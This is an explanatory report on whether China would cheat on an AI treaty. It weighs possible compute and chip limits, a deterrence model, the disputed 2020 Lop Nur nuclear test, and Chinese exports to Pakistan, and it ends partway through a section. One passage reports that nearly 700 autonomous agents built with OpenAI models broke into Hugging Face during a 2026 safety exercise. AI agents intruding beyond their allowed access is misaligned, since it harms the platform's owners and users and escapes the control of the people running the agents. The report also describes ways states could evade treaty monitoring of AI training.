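# Whether China Would Cheat on an AI Treaty, and How Cheating in Arms Control Is Detected

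## What an AI treaty could require and what counts as cheating

An AI treaty is a commitment between states, legally binding or political, that limits how they develop or use artificial intelligence. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system a state may build. Proposals for one usually centre on the United States and China, because most leading AI companies are based there. Supporters fear that a race between the two countries will produce AI systems that nobody controls or weapons that upset the military balance. A common objection is that China would sign, secretly break the treaty and get away with it, so the limits would bind only the side that complied.

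The objection that China would cheat on an AI treaty is a version of an older complaint about arms agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, describes the complaint that without strict enforcement, the United States abides by the terms while others do not. The objection combines a claim about China's intentions with a claim about whether cheating would be detected. China's conduct under nuclear, export, chemical and environmental commitments is relevant to the first claim, and the history of states that hid weapons programmes from inspectors is relevant to the second. But what counts as cheating depends on the rules, and the rules for AI development do not exist yet, so the argument has to start from what they might be.

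### US-China diplomacy in December 2026

So far, the United States and China have two channels for talking about AI, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on at their Washington summit in late September 2026. According to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua, one is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and the other is a channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the same terms from the White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's name for it. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would call for a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies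 to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on China for the American side, described the purpose of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

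The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), 杨 and 王 (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. A day later, Bessent described a more definite agreement on CNBC. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports him saying that humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and the Chinese readout doesn't mention military decisions. There is a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans, which Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí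 rozhodovat algoritmus* recalled. Even so, an American minister's account of what Xi accepted in a private meeting would be weak ground for later accusing China of a breach.

There is little sign that a firmer agreement is coming. The Chinese readout mentions a future action plan for "strategic stability" but no session of the AI dialogue. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want regulations, but in the same week he declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in an interview that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Nothing the two countries have agreed limits AI development, so either could train a model of any size without violating it.

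### What a treaty might limit

The best guide to a treaty that would limit AI development is a draft by private researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI that outperforms humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft. It is far stricter than anything either government has discussed, but it is useful here because it includes several kinds of limit, each of which could be broken in a different way.

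**Caps on training compute.** Compute is the processing capacity, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The compute used to train a model is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed cap. A state would breach the rules by secretly training a model above the cap, or by carrying out a run between the two thresholds without approval.

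**Registration and monitoring of chips and data centres.** The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit supports the cap by slowing training on unmonitored chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves half that rate, 16 chips need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A hidden site with 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million at 2025 prices, would reach 10^24 in about two weeks.

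A forbidden training run can be over in two weeks, but a forbidden stock of chips has to be kept somewhere for much longer, so inspectors are more likely to find the chips than to catch the run. A country would breach the registration rule if it had an undeclared data centre or unregistered chips, or if the operators of a declared site claimed to be running an existing model while training a new one.

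**Bans on research or military uses.** Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the treaty's monitoring, because better algorithms make any cap on compute less effective. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall about threefold a year. After three years at that pace, a training run at the cap would produce a model that takes 27 times as much compute to train today. A team could break the ban by working secretly on forbidden methods, without a large building that could be photographed. To catch such work, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and on the small number of people with the skills, which it estimates at thousands or tens of thousands.

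A ban on military uses would be even harder to check. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could satisfy the understanding that Bessent described by approving a whole operation, or would have to confirm every strike. If that understanding became a treaty rule, no act would be a clear breach until the parties settled this question. Even then, the difference between a weapon that needs human approval to fire and one that does not may be in the software.

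### Four ways to break or escape an agreement

The objection that China would cheat concerns **covert violation**, in which a state secretly breaks a treaty while claiming to comply. Detection matters most for this kind of cheating because the other parties cannot respond to a breach they don't know about.

**Open withdrawal** is different, and often lawful. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020, after accusing Russia of violating both. Withdrawal gives the other parties some warning, but it may be short. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft, which lets existing chips keep running, might leave little time to stop a country that decided to break it.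 They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

A state can also follow the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose by **exploiting a loophole**. American export controls are a recent example, though they are one country's law and not a treaty. They restricted which AI chips Chinese companies could buy, but the companies could still rent computing power in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that remote access too, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Under a compute cap, a state might carry out a series of training runs that each stay just below the threshold and build on one another. The other side would probably call this cheating,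 but if the treaty permits it, the remedy is to improve the treaty's wording.

A **breach by a company** may happen with the state's tolerance or without its knowledge. Arms treaties make governments answer for people under their jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to forbid its citizens and companies from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do. The problem is larger for AI because private companies do most of the work and do not always control what they have built. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Under a treaty against such intrusions, the United States would have had to answer for an act its government had not ordered. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a government tolerated a breach or missed it.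 The best test is how the government responds when shown the evidence.

### Treaties, inspectors and accusations

Past cases of cheating come mostly from four treaties.

- The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five states, China among them, to have nuclear weapons and obliges its other members to do without. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks those other members through safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and visits that is meant to show whether nuclear material has gone into weapons.
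- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons outright, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its members.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate; the United States rejected a protocol that would have added verification.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions and has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Its provisional organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

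Inspectors usually start from a declaration, a state's own account of the sites, materials or equipment that a treaty covers. They check it through on-site inspections and environmental sampling, which means testing dust, soil, air or swabs for traces of undeclared work. Governments also monitor compliance using national technical means, such as satellites, seismic stations and intercepted communications. Defectors, whistleblowers and purchase records have also exposed secret programmes.

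Many public accusations against China come from a compliance report that the US State Department must by law send to Congress each year. It covers how well the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament commitments. The report has a public version and a classified one. Findings in the public version range from a plain statement that a country has violated a treaty to "concerns" about its conduct.

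Such a finding deserves weight because the department can draw on satellite images and intercepted communications that no university or newspaper has. But it is still an accusation by a rival. Most of the evidence stays secret, the accused state gets no hearing, and an administration may want a finding that helps it leave a treaty or fund a weapon. The same is true of Chinese or Russian charges against the United States.

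The more likely an accuser is to allege a violation when none occurred, the less its accusation should raise an outsider's suspicion. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a violation took place. If the accuser would allege a violation in 80% of cases where one occurred and 20% of cases where none did, the accusation raises the outsider's estimate to 50%. If the second figure were 60% instead, the estimate would rise only to 25%. Confirmation by a body with its own access, such as the IAEA, can raise it much more.

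### When detection deters

A treaty can work even if some violations would go undetected, as long as the risk of discovery deters states from cheating. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and d the detection probability, meaning the chance that others discover the violation within a stated time. If complying is worth zero, the average value of cheating is (1 − d) × G − d × L, which is positive when d is below G/(G + L). If G = 9 and L = 1, the detection probability must exceed 90% to deter cheating.

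| Gain and loss | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| G = 9, L = 1 | above 90% |
| G = 9, L = 9 | above 50% |
| G = 9, L = 81 | above 10% |
| G = 9, L = 1, but punishment follows only half the time | above about 95% |
| G = 9, L = 1, but a caught cheater keeps half the gain | no probability is enough |

The bottom row drops the simple formula's assumption that a caught cheater gains nothing. A state that keeps half the gain still comes out ahead by 3.5 even when it is certain to be caught. This matters more for AI than for most weapons, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and keep, whereas a half-built enrichment plant produces no bomb. Other states therefore need to detect cheating early enough to respond before the violator has a decisive advantage. If 30% of the remaining violations were caught each year, it would take seven years to catch more than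 90% of them.

The formula also holds only if the punishment is credible. Scher and colleagues list diplomacy, sanctions and, if those fail, measures to disrupt the forbidden project. Beijing would know that sanctions on an economy of China's size would also hurt the countries imposing them. The surest penalty might be the end of the treaty, which would free the other side to race again. How much that would deter China depends on how dangerous its leaders think the race is. Raising L also has a drawback, because penalties can fall on the innocent. With G = 9 and L = 81, a 10% chance that a compliant state suffers the same penalty after a false alarm raises the required detection probability from 10% to 19%, because it makes compliance less attractive.

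Finally, the calculation treats the state as a single actor weighing gains against losses. A military laboratory or a company might collect most of the gain while the country as a whole bears the loss, so a threat that deters the president may not deter the laboratory's director. Deterrence also depends on the would-be cheater's own estimate of d, so a government that overrates its secrecy may cheat under a treaty that would catch it.

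## The alleged Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020

The most direct accusation that China secretly broke an arms control commitment concerns a small tremor in its western desert on 22 June 2020. The United States says China caused the tremor by testing a nuclear weapon underground, and that it muffled the blast to escape detection. China denies this, and independent seismologists can't tell who is right.

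### From suspicion to accusation

American officials began to voice suspicions in 2019. In May, Robert Ashley, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that China was using explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur, the site in Xinjiang where it tested nuclear weapons until 1996. In August, the State Department wrote in its compliance report that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The report did not find a violation, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The 2020 report added that China often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory. Christopher Ford, who helped to prepare the 2020 report as a senior State Department official, writes in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026) that officials drafted it before the tremor of 22 June and put further evidence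 in a classified annex.

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, openly accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had also prepared tests with explosive yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15,000 tons. He said the Chinese military hid its tests because it knew they violated its commitments.

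On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, recorded it. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Six days later in Geneva, he described it more cautiously as "a probable explosion", Newsday reported.

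Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said his country had always kept its promise to suspend testing and had never acted against the test ban treaty.

### What China has promised

China signed the CTBT in 1996. The treaty enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), a paper for the German research institute SWP, argues that signatories already have a duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties not to undermine the treaty's purpose. China has also declared a moratorium on testing, which is a political promise.

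A secret test would therefore break China's duty as a signatory and its public promise, but not a treaty in force. This difference matters little for judging whether China would keep an AI agreement, which might also be a political commitment rather than a binding treaty. China still claims to comply, so a secret test would be a covert violation for the purpose of judging trust.

The parties have argued more over what counts as a test. The United States reads the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Experiments that stay below that threshold are legal, and American scientists conduct them in Nevada. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Rodgers and Bermudez object that the treaty contains no agreed definition of a nuclear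 test. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) maintained that every signatory shares the zero-yield reading. Ashley had accused China of helping Russia weaken a joint statement that would have confirmed that reading. The dispute is about experiments near the threshold, and a nuclear explosion of even 10 tons, the smallest size that American officials have suggested for the 2020 event, would be far above it.

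### How seismologists recognise a nuclear test

The CTBTO's monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 are certified. Some detect sound in the oceans or low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Seismometers are the main instruments for detecting underground tests. Analysts compare the times at which a tremor reaches different stations to locate its source, then study the shape of the waves to judge what caused it.

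An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions. This mostly creates compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction the wave travels. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which creates strong shear waves that move the ground from side to side. If the compressional waves are unusually strong compared with the shear waves, the source may be an explosion.

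The comparison is much less reliable at a single station. An earthquake sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others, so a station in the wrong direction may receive weak shear waves and record something that looks like a blast. Stations on several sides would show the uneven pattern and locate the event more precisely than one distant station can.

Larger seismic events are easier to identify, as two earthquakes in Iran show. After tremors of magnitude 4.0 and 4.2 on 5 October 2024, social media users claimed that Iran had tested a bomb. More than 25 stations had recorded the events, and CTBTO analysts found them consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, was still rejecting the rumour in April 2026, according to Rudaw. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the Lop Nur event shook the ground about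 one-eighteenth as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake would have.

The CTBTO (2026) says its network can recognise explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. Seismologists can recognise smaller explosions at old test sites by comparing them with records of earlier blasts. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which put the limit at such sites as low as a few tons. The network recorded the tremor of 22 June 2020 even though it was far below the official threshold, but its cause is hard to identify.

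### How a cavity hides an explosion

Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and shakes the rock, and much of that motion travels outwards as seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas instead. The gas pushes the walls more gently, so the seismic waves are much weaker and the explosion appears much smaller from far away.

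The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the method in 2012. According to Liang's summary, the greatest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, while the academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 400-ton test in rock would then look like an explosion of 10 to 20 tons. The reduction also depends on the cavity's shape. Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that experiments with chemical explosives in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved a factor of only about 5 to 10.

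| Where a 400-ton explosion takes place | Reduction | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly into rock | none | 400 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 40 to 80 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 10 to 20 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | up to 70 | about 6 tons |

Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang reports that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other rock, so the range for hard rock is safer to use.

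The method is expensive and risky. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for a cavity that could hide a 1,000-ton explosion. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, a 400-ton test requires a radius of about 15 metres, and workers must dig out and dispose of about 13,000 cubic metres of rock. Hard rock tends to crack, which can let radioactive gas reach the surface. Weapons scientists also cannot be sure in advance how well the cavity will muffle the blast, so the explosion may still produce a signal that reveals the test.

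Yeaw estimated that the 2020 event had a nuclear yield of 10 tons if the explosion was packed into hard rock. If it took place in a cavity, the yield would be 20 to 40 times larger, or 200 to 400 tons, which fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". Rombach takes this as a strong sign of a nuclear explosion, because the chemical blasts in permitted weapons experiments are less powerful. But the argument is circular, because the larger figure assumes that China used a cavity, and the signal alone doesn't show that it did. Without a cavity, by Yeaw's own calculation, 5 tons of conventional explosive could have produced the signal. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, likewise said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the tremor.

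### What independent analysts found

On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO stated that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that later analysis had not changed that finding. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, which were so far below the threshold that it could not determine their cause from this data. The two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor that is too small to identify as a test. The first statement is weak evidence that China did not conduct a test, because the CTBTO would probably have reported the same thing if China had exploded a 10-ton device.

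Rombach interprets the two signals, 12 seconds apart, as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it created. He thinks neither an earthquake nor ordinary mining would produce this pattern, but *Science* reported that closely spaced earthquakes can look the same. The CTBTO's published coordinates give Rombach's interpretation little support, because they put the two events about 60 km apart, and a cavity would collapse where the explosion happened. The estimated positions of such weak signals could be far off, though, so the distance does not rule out a collapse.

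NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found the 9:18 signal independently. Its seismologists saw compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, as in an explosion. They also warned that an earthquake can look like this from one station, and that they could not locate the event precisely. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that a natural event was still possible.

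Kitov looked for events that the routine analysis might have missed. The CTBTO's standard software detects a signal when the ground motion rises sharply above the background noise. Kitov instead searched for stretches of recording that resembled the waves from 76 earlier events in the region, a technique that can reveal signals about ten times weaker. He found 30 candidate events from 21 to 23 June, 12 of them on the 22nd. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, compared with about 11 if the events had been spread evenly through the day. Kitov suspects that most came from open-pit mining and other industry.

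This shows that small tremors are common in the region and that many are probably man-made, so the 9:18 event could plausibly have an innocent cause. But the list does not settle the claim. Kitov's software produced it automatically, no analyst has reviewed it, and Kitov does not identify any of the candidates as the alleged test. The method also relies on similarity to earlier events nearby, so it could miss a blast in a new place. Yeaw argued that the waves came from a single explosion, which is not typical of mining.

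Satellite images have been no more conclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But China could have tested elsewhere at the large site, or in one of these tunnels without disturbing the surface. Images from later years show new tunnels, roads and drilling rigs. Renny Babiarz, a satellite imagery analyst, told *Science* that two recently dug shafts were most likely for nuclear explosions. This construction may be evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show whether China tested in June 2020, and Rombach notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

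Even Rombach, who takes the accusation more seriously than NORSAR does, called the evidence inconclusive in August 2026. Outsiders can neither prove nor dismiss an accusation about an event this far below the threshold. The accused state can't easily clear itself either, because the same ambiguous signal is on record whether or not it cheated.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to help resolve disputes of this kind. Inspectors could measure small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance, which may reveal a hidden cavity or damaged rock. They could also send artificial vibrations into the ground and look for voids in the echoes. Such inspections could test the US accusation, but they can't take place until the treaty enters into force. The United States is one of the states preventing that, because it has not ratified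 the treaty. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify a test ban in China and Russia.

Inspectors would also have needed to arrive soon after the event, because some of the radioactive gases that an underground explosion releases decay within weeks. The United States made its charge public more than five years later. A cavity could still be there, but inspectors would need to know where to look for it.

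China could do more to resolve the matter. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from stations much closer to Lop Nur, and he wants China to share them. It has not, and Yeaw says it refused to allow foreign seismic stations as near to Lop Nur as the United States allows at its test site in Nevada. This is only mildly suspicious, because China keeps most of its nuclear programme secret and might withhold the data even if it were innocent.

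The American government may also have better evidence than it has released. Intercepted conversations, pictures of equipment going into a tunnel or radioactive traces collected by aircraft could all distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. Ford believes that such intelligence exists. He points out that DiNanno spoke of several tests and claimed to know the yields that China had planned, and that one seismic recording could not reveal either. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) adds that the assessments go back to the Biden administration and that members of Congress with access to them have not disputed them. This suggests that the officials were confident, but American intelligence agencies have been confident and wrong before, and PISM does not rule out a misreading.

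Better science could reduce the uncertainty. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to study how to detect a decoupled blast, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The experiment also used radiotracers, substances that scientists can track as they spread. The agency will use the results to check its models and improve its detection software. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar US experiments between 2021 and 2023 may explain why DiNanno was so much more definite than earlier officials. If so, publishing the results of those experiments would let others apply the same methods to the 2020 recording.

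### Motives on both sides

China has a plausible reason to test. It carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, with fairly crude instruments, while the United States conducted more than 1,000. China therefore has less data for the computer simulations that have replaced testing, and it is now building many more warheads. According to the National Academies, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve warhead designs. The value of a test in 2020 would therefore depend on its true size, which a cavity could have hidden.

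The alleged test may have had a purpose other than developing a new weapon. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment said there were benign and less benign reasons to plan for such yields. China might be running safety tests to check that a warhead will not explode if an accident sets off part of its conventional explosive. Rodgers and Bermudez recall that an American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons. A similar accident in China would show carelessness and a willingness to cover it up. A cavity dug in advance to muffle a nuclear blast would be much stronger evidence of planned cheating, which is why the unproven claim about decoupling matters so much.

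The United States has an interest in the charge too. On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the country would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before he accused China. Yeaw cited China and Russia as the standard for "equal basis". The American moratorium also permits a return to testing if another state tests. Ford, who finds the accusation highly credible, suggested small American nuclear tests to his superiors at the State Department in 2019 or 2020 and has argued for them publicly since 2024. DiNanno made the accusation just after the expiry of New START, which had limited American and Russian warheads, and called in the same speech for an arms control arrangement that includes China.

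Some facts count against the idea that Washington invented the charge to justify testing. American officials raised their concerns in 2019, years before Trump's announcement. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* cites press reports that his first administration was discussing an explosive test by May 2020. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has since said that the tests Trump ordered will not involve nuclear explosions. The United States would also have the most to lose if countries generally resumed testing, because it already has the best data and its rivals would catch up.

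American officials probably believe their claim about Lop Nur, but they had reasons to interpret an ambiguous signal in the way that suited them, and they have not published the evidence that would resolve the ambiguity. The case should make outsiders think it more likely that China has cheated, but it is not strong enough to treat the alleged 2020 test as an established violation.

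## China's nuclear and missile exports to Pakistan

The evidence that China helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons and missiles is much stronger than the public evidence for the Lop Nur accusation, which is one faint tremor. The evidence on Pakistan includes sightings of launch vehicles, intercepted messages and a bomb design. During the years of these exports, China went from rejecting the international rules to accepting most of them, so the exports show how it behaved under weaker and stronger promises.

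### A bomb design and uranium for two weapons

In the early 1980s China belonged to neither the NPT nor the IAEA. It regarded the NPT as an unequal treaty that let the great powers keep their arsenals. Pakistan was its close partner against India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to a 1983 US intelligence estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), Beijing had exported nuclear materials without safeguards since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency".

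American officials became more certain over several years that China was helping Pakistan's nuclear program. In December 1979 the CIA had no hard evidence of this. By June 1983 State Department analysts believed that China had helped Pakistan with the production of material for bombs and "possibly also nuclear weapon design", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

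China's assurances were vague. Declassified cables published by the National Security Archive (2004), an American research institute, show that in 1982 Chinese diplomats privately denied helping any country develop nuclear weapons but refused to give "an unequivocal answer" about Pakistan. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a White House toast that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. An American reader noted in the margin of the embassy's cable that the statement did not cover the future. Chinese officials privately agreed that it covered future conduct too, but the United States never got that in writing.

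The fullest account of the transfer comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, and is summarised in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015). Khan claimed that in 1982 China supplied 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, along with 15 tons of uranium gas for enrichment and the blueprint of a weapon that China had already tested. In return, China received centrifuge technology that Khan had acquired in Europe. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, knew of no other case in which a nuclear power had given a non-nuclear country weapons-grade uranium for military use.

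The United States confronted China in private but avoided the subject in public. It needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, and American companies hoped to sell reactors to China.

### How the design came to light in Libya

Khan was also selling enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. After Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, American and British intelligence officers found Chinese-language material among bomb design documents that Libya had obtained from Pakistan. According to press reports cited by Kan, the design was for a compact bomb that a missile could carry, and China had tested it in 1966. In February 2004 the CIA's director, George Tenet, publicly confirmed that Khan's network existed.

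The National Security Archive considers the Libyan papers the first conclusive public evidence linking China to Pakistan's weapons programme. The papers support Khan's claim about the design but not his claim about the uranium. Khan had a motive to implicate governments, because Pakistan had disgraced him for his private sales.

This evidence became public about 21 years after the transfer, because one of Khan's customers changed its policy. People abroad know about any secret export, and the exporter cannot control what they do later. A secret AI project inside China would have no such customer, but it might depend on foreign suppliers for smuggled chips.

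### The M-11 and a promise with a gap

The next dispute was about the M-11, a Chinese missile with a range of about 300 km. The relevant rules were the Missile Technology Control Regime, voluntary guidelines that Western countries introduced in 1987. They restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg, the estimated minimum weight of a simple nuclear warhead, over at least 300 km. The strictest rules (Category I) cover complete missiles and their main sections, and looser ones (Category II) cover many smaller components.

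In April 1991 newspapers reported that US intelligence had seen M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan. According to the State Department's *Chinese have sold the M-11 short-range missile to Pakistan* (1991), China's ambassador acknowledged in June that his country had sold Pakistan a missile he believed was the M-11. He said it was within the guidelines, which China had not yet promised to follow. The United States imposed sanctions under its own laws anyway, blocking exports of fast computers, missile technology and satellites for launch on Chinese rockets.

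China made its promise to get these sanctions lifted. In November 1991, with no Chinese official beside him, Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing that China intended to observe the guidelines and that Americans understood this to cover the M-11. According to the Congressional Research Service's 1996 report *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a foreign ministry spokesman at first said only that China "may consider" observing the guidelines, but the United States received a firmer letter in February 1992 and lifted the sanctions in March.

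But no public Chinese statement named the M-11. The missile could reportedly carry 800 kg for 280 km, so China argued that it fell short of the 300 km limit. The United States answered that it would fly farther with a 500 kg warhead. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) concludes that Chinese officials knew how Washington understood the promise and broke it anyway.

China may have broken its missile promise in retaliation for an American arms sale. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China considered the sale a violation of a 1982 agreement on American arms sales and threatened to reconsider its promise. M-11 equipment reached Pakistan in November, and within weeks newspapers reported that intelligence analysts had seen about two dozen missiles there. If China was retaliating, it treated its promise as part of a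 wider bargain and stopped honouring it when it thought the United States had cheated.

### Why Washington avoided a finding

US law required sanctions once the government formally determined that a transfer had occurred. In August 1993 the Clinton administration found "unambiguous evidence" that China had shipped missile components, but it was unsure whether China had shipped complete missiles (Scherr and Dybvik 1993, *China, Pakistan Hit by US Sanctions for Missile Deal*). It therefore imposed the milder Category II sanctions. China denied breaking its promise.

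The administration expected these sanctions to affect $400 million to $500 million of trade a year, mainly American satellite sales. Satellite makers lobbied against them, and within days the administration offered to negotiate. In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, which settled the dispute over range. The United States lifted the sanctions after 14 months instead of the planned two years.

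By July 1995 most US intelligence agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 complete M-11s were in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. Their evidence came from intercepted communications, human sources and satellite photographs of the crates, but they had no picture of a missile outside one. If the US government had found that the missiles were complete, it would have had to impose Category I sanctions, which would also have hit Chinese exports to the United States. A senior official complained that the State Department wanted "an actual photo showing a Chinese rocket marked M-11", according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*.

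The Clinton administration determined in 2000 that China had transferred complete missiles, and immediately waived the sanctions in return for another pledge. US intelligence had noticed the shipments within weeks, but the formal finding took eight years and brought almost no penalty. Early detection therefore probably did little to deter China.

When a finding forces a government to punish an important trading partner, officials have a reason to demand more proof, so the findings Washington did make are less likely to be false alarms. Leaks to newspapers need more caution, because some of the officials behind them probably wanted sanctions.

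### Ring magnets and the 1996 pledge

China joined the NPT in March 1992, and the treaty then forbade it to help any non-nuclear state make nuclear weapons. Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear state under the treaty, although it never joined.

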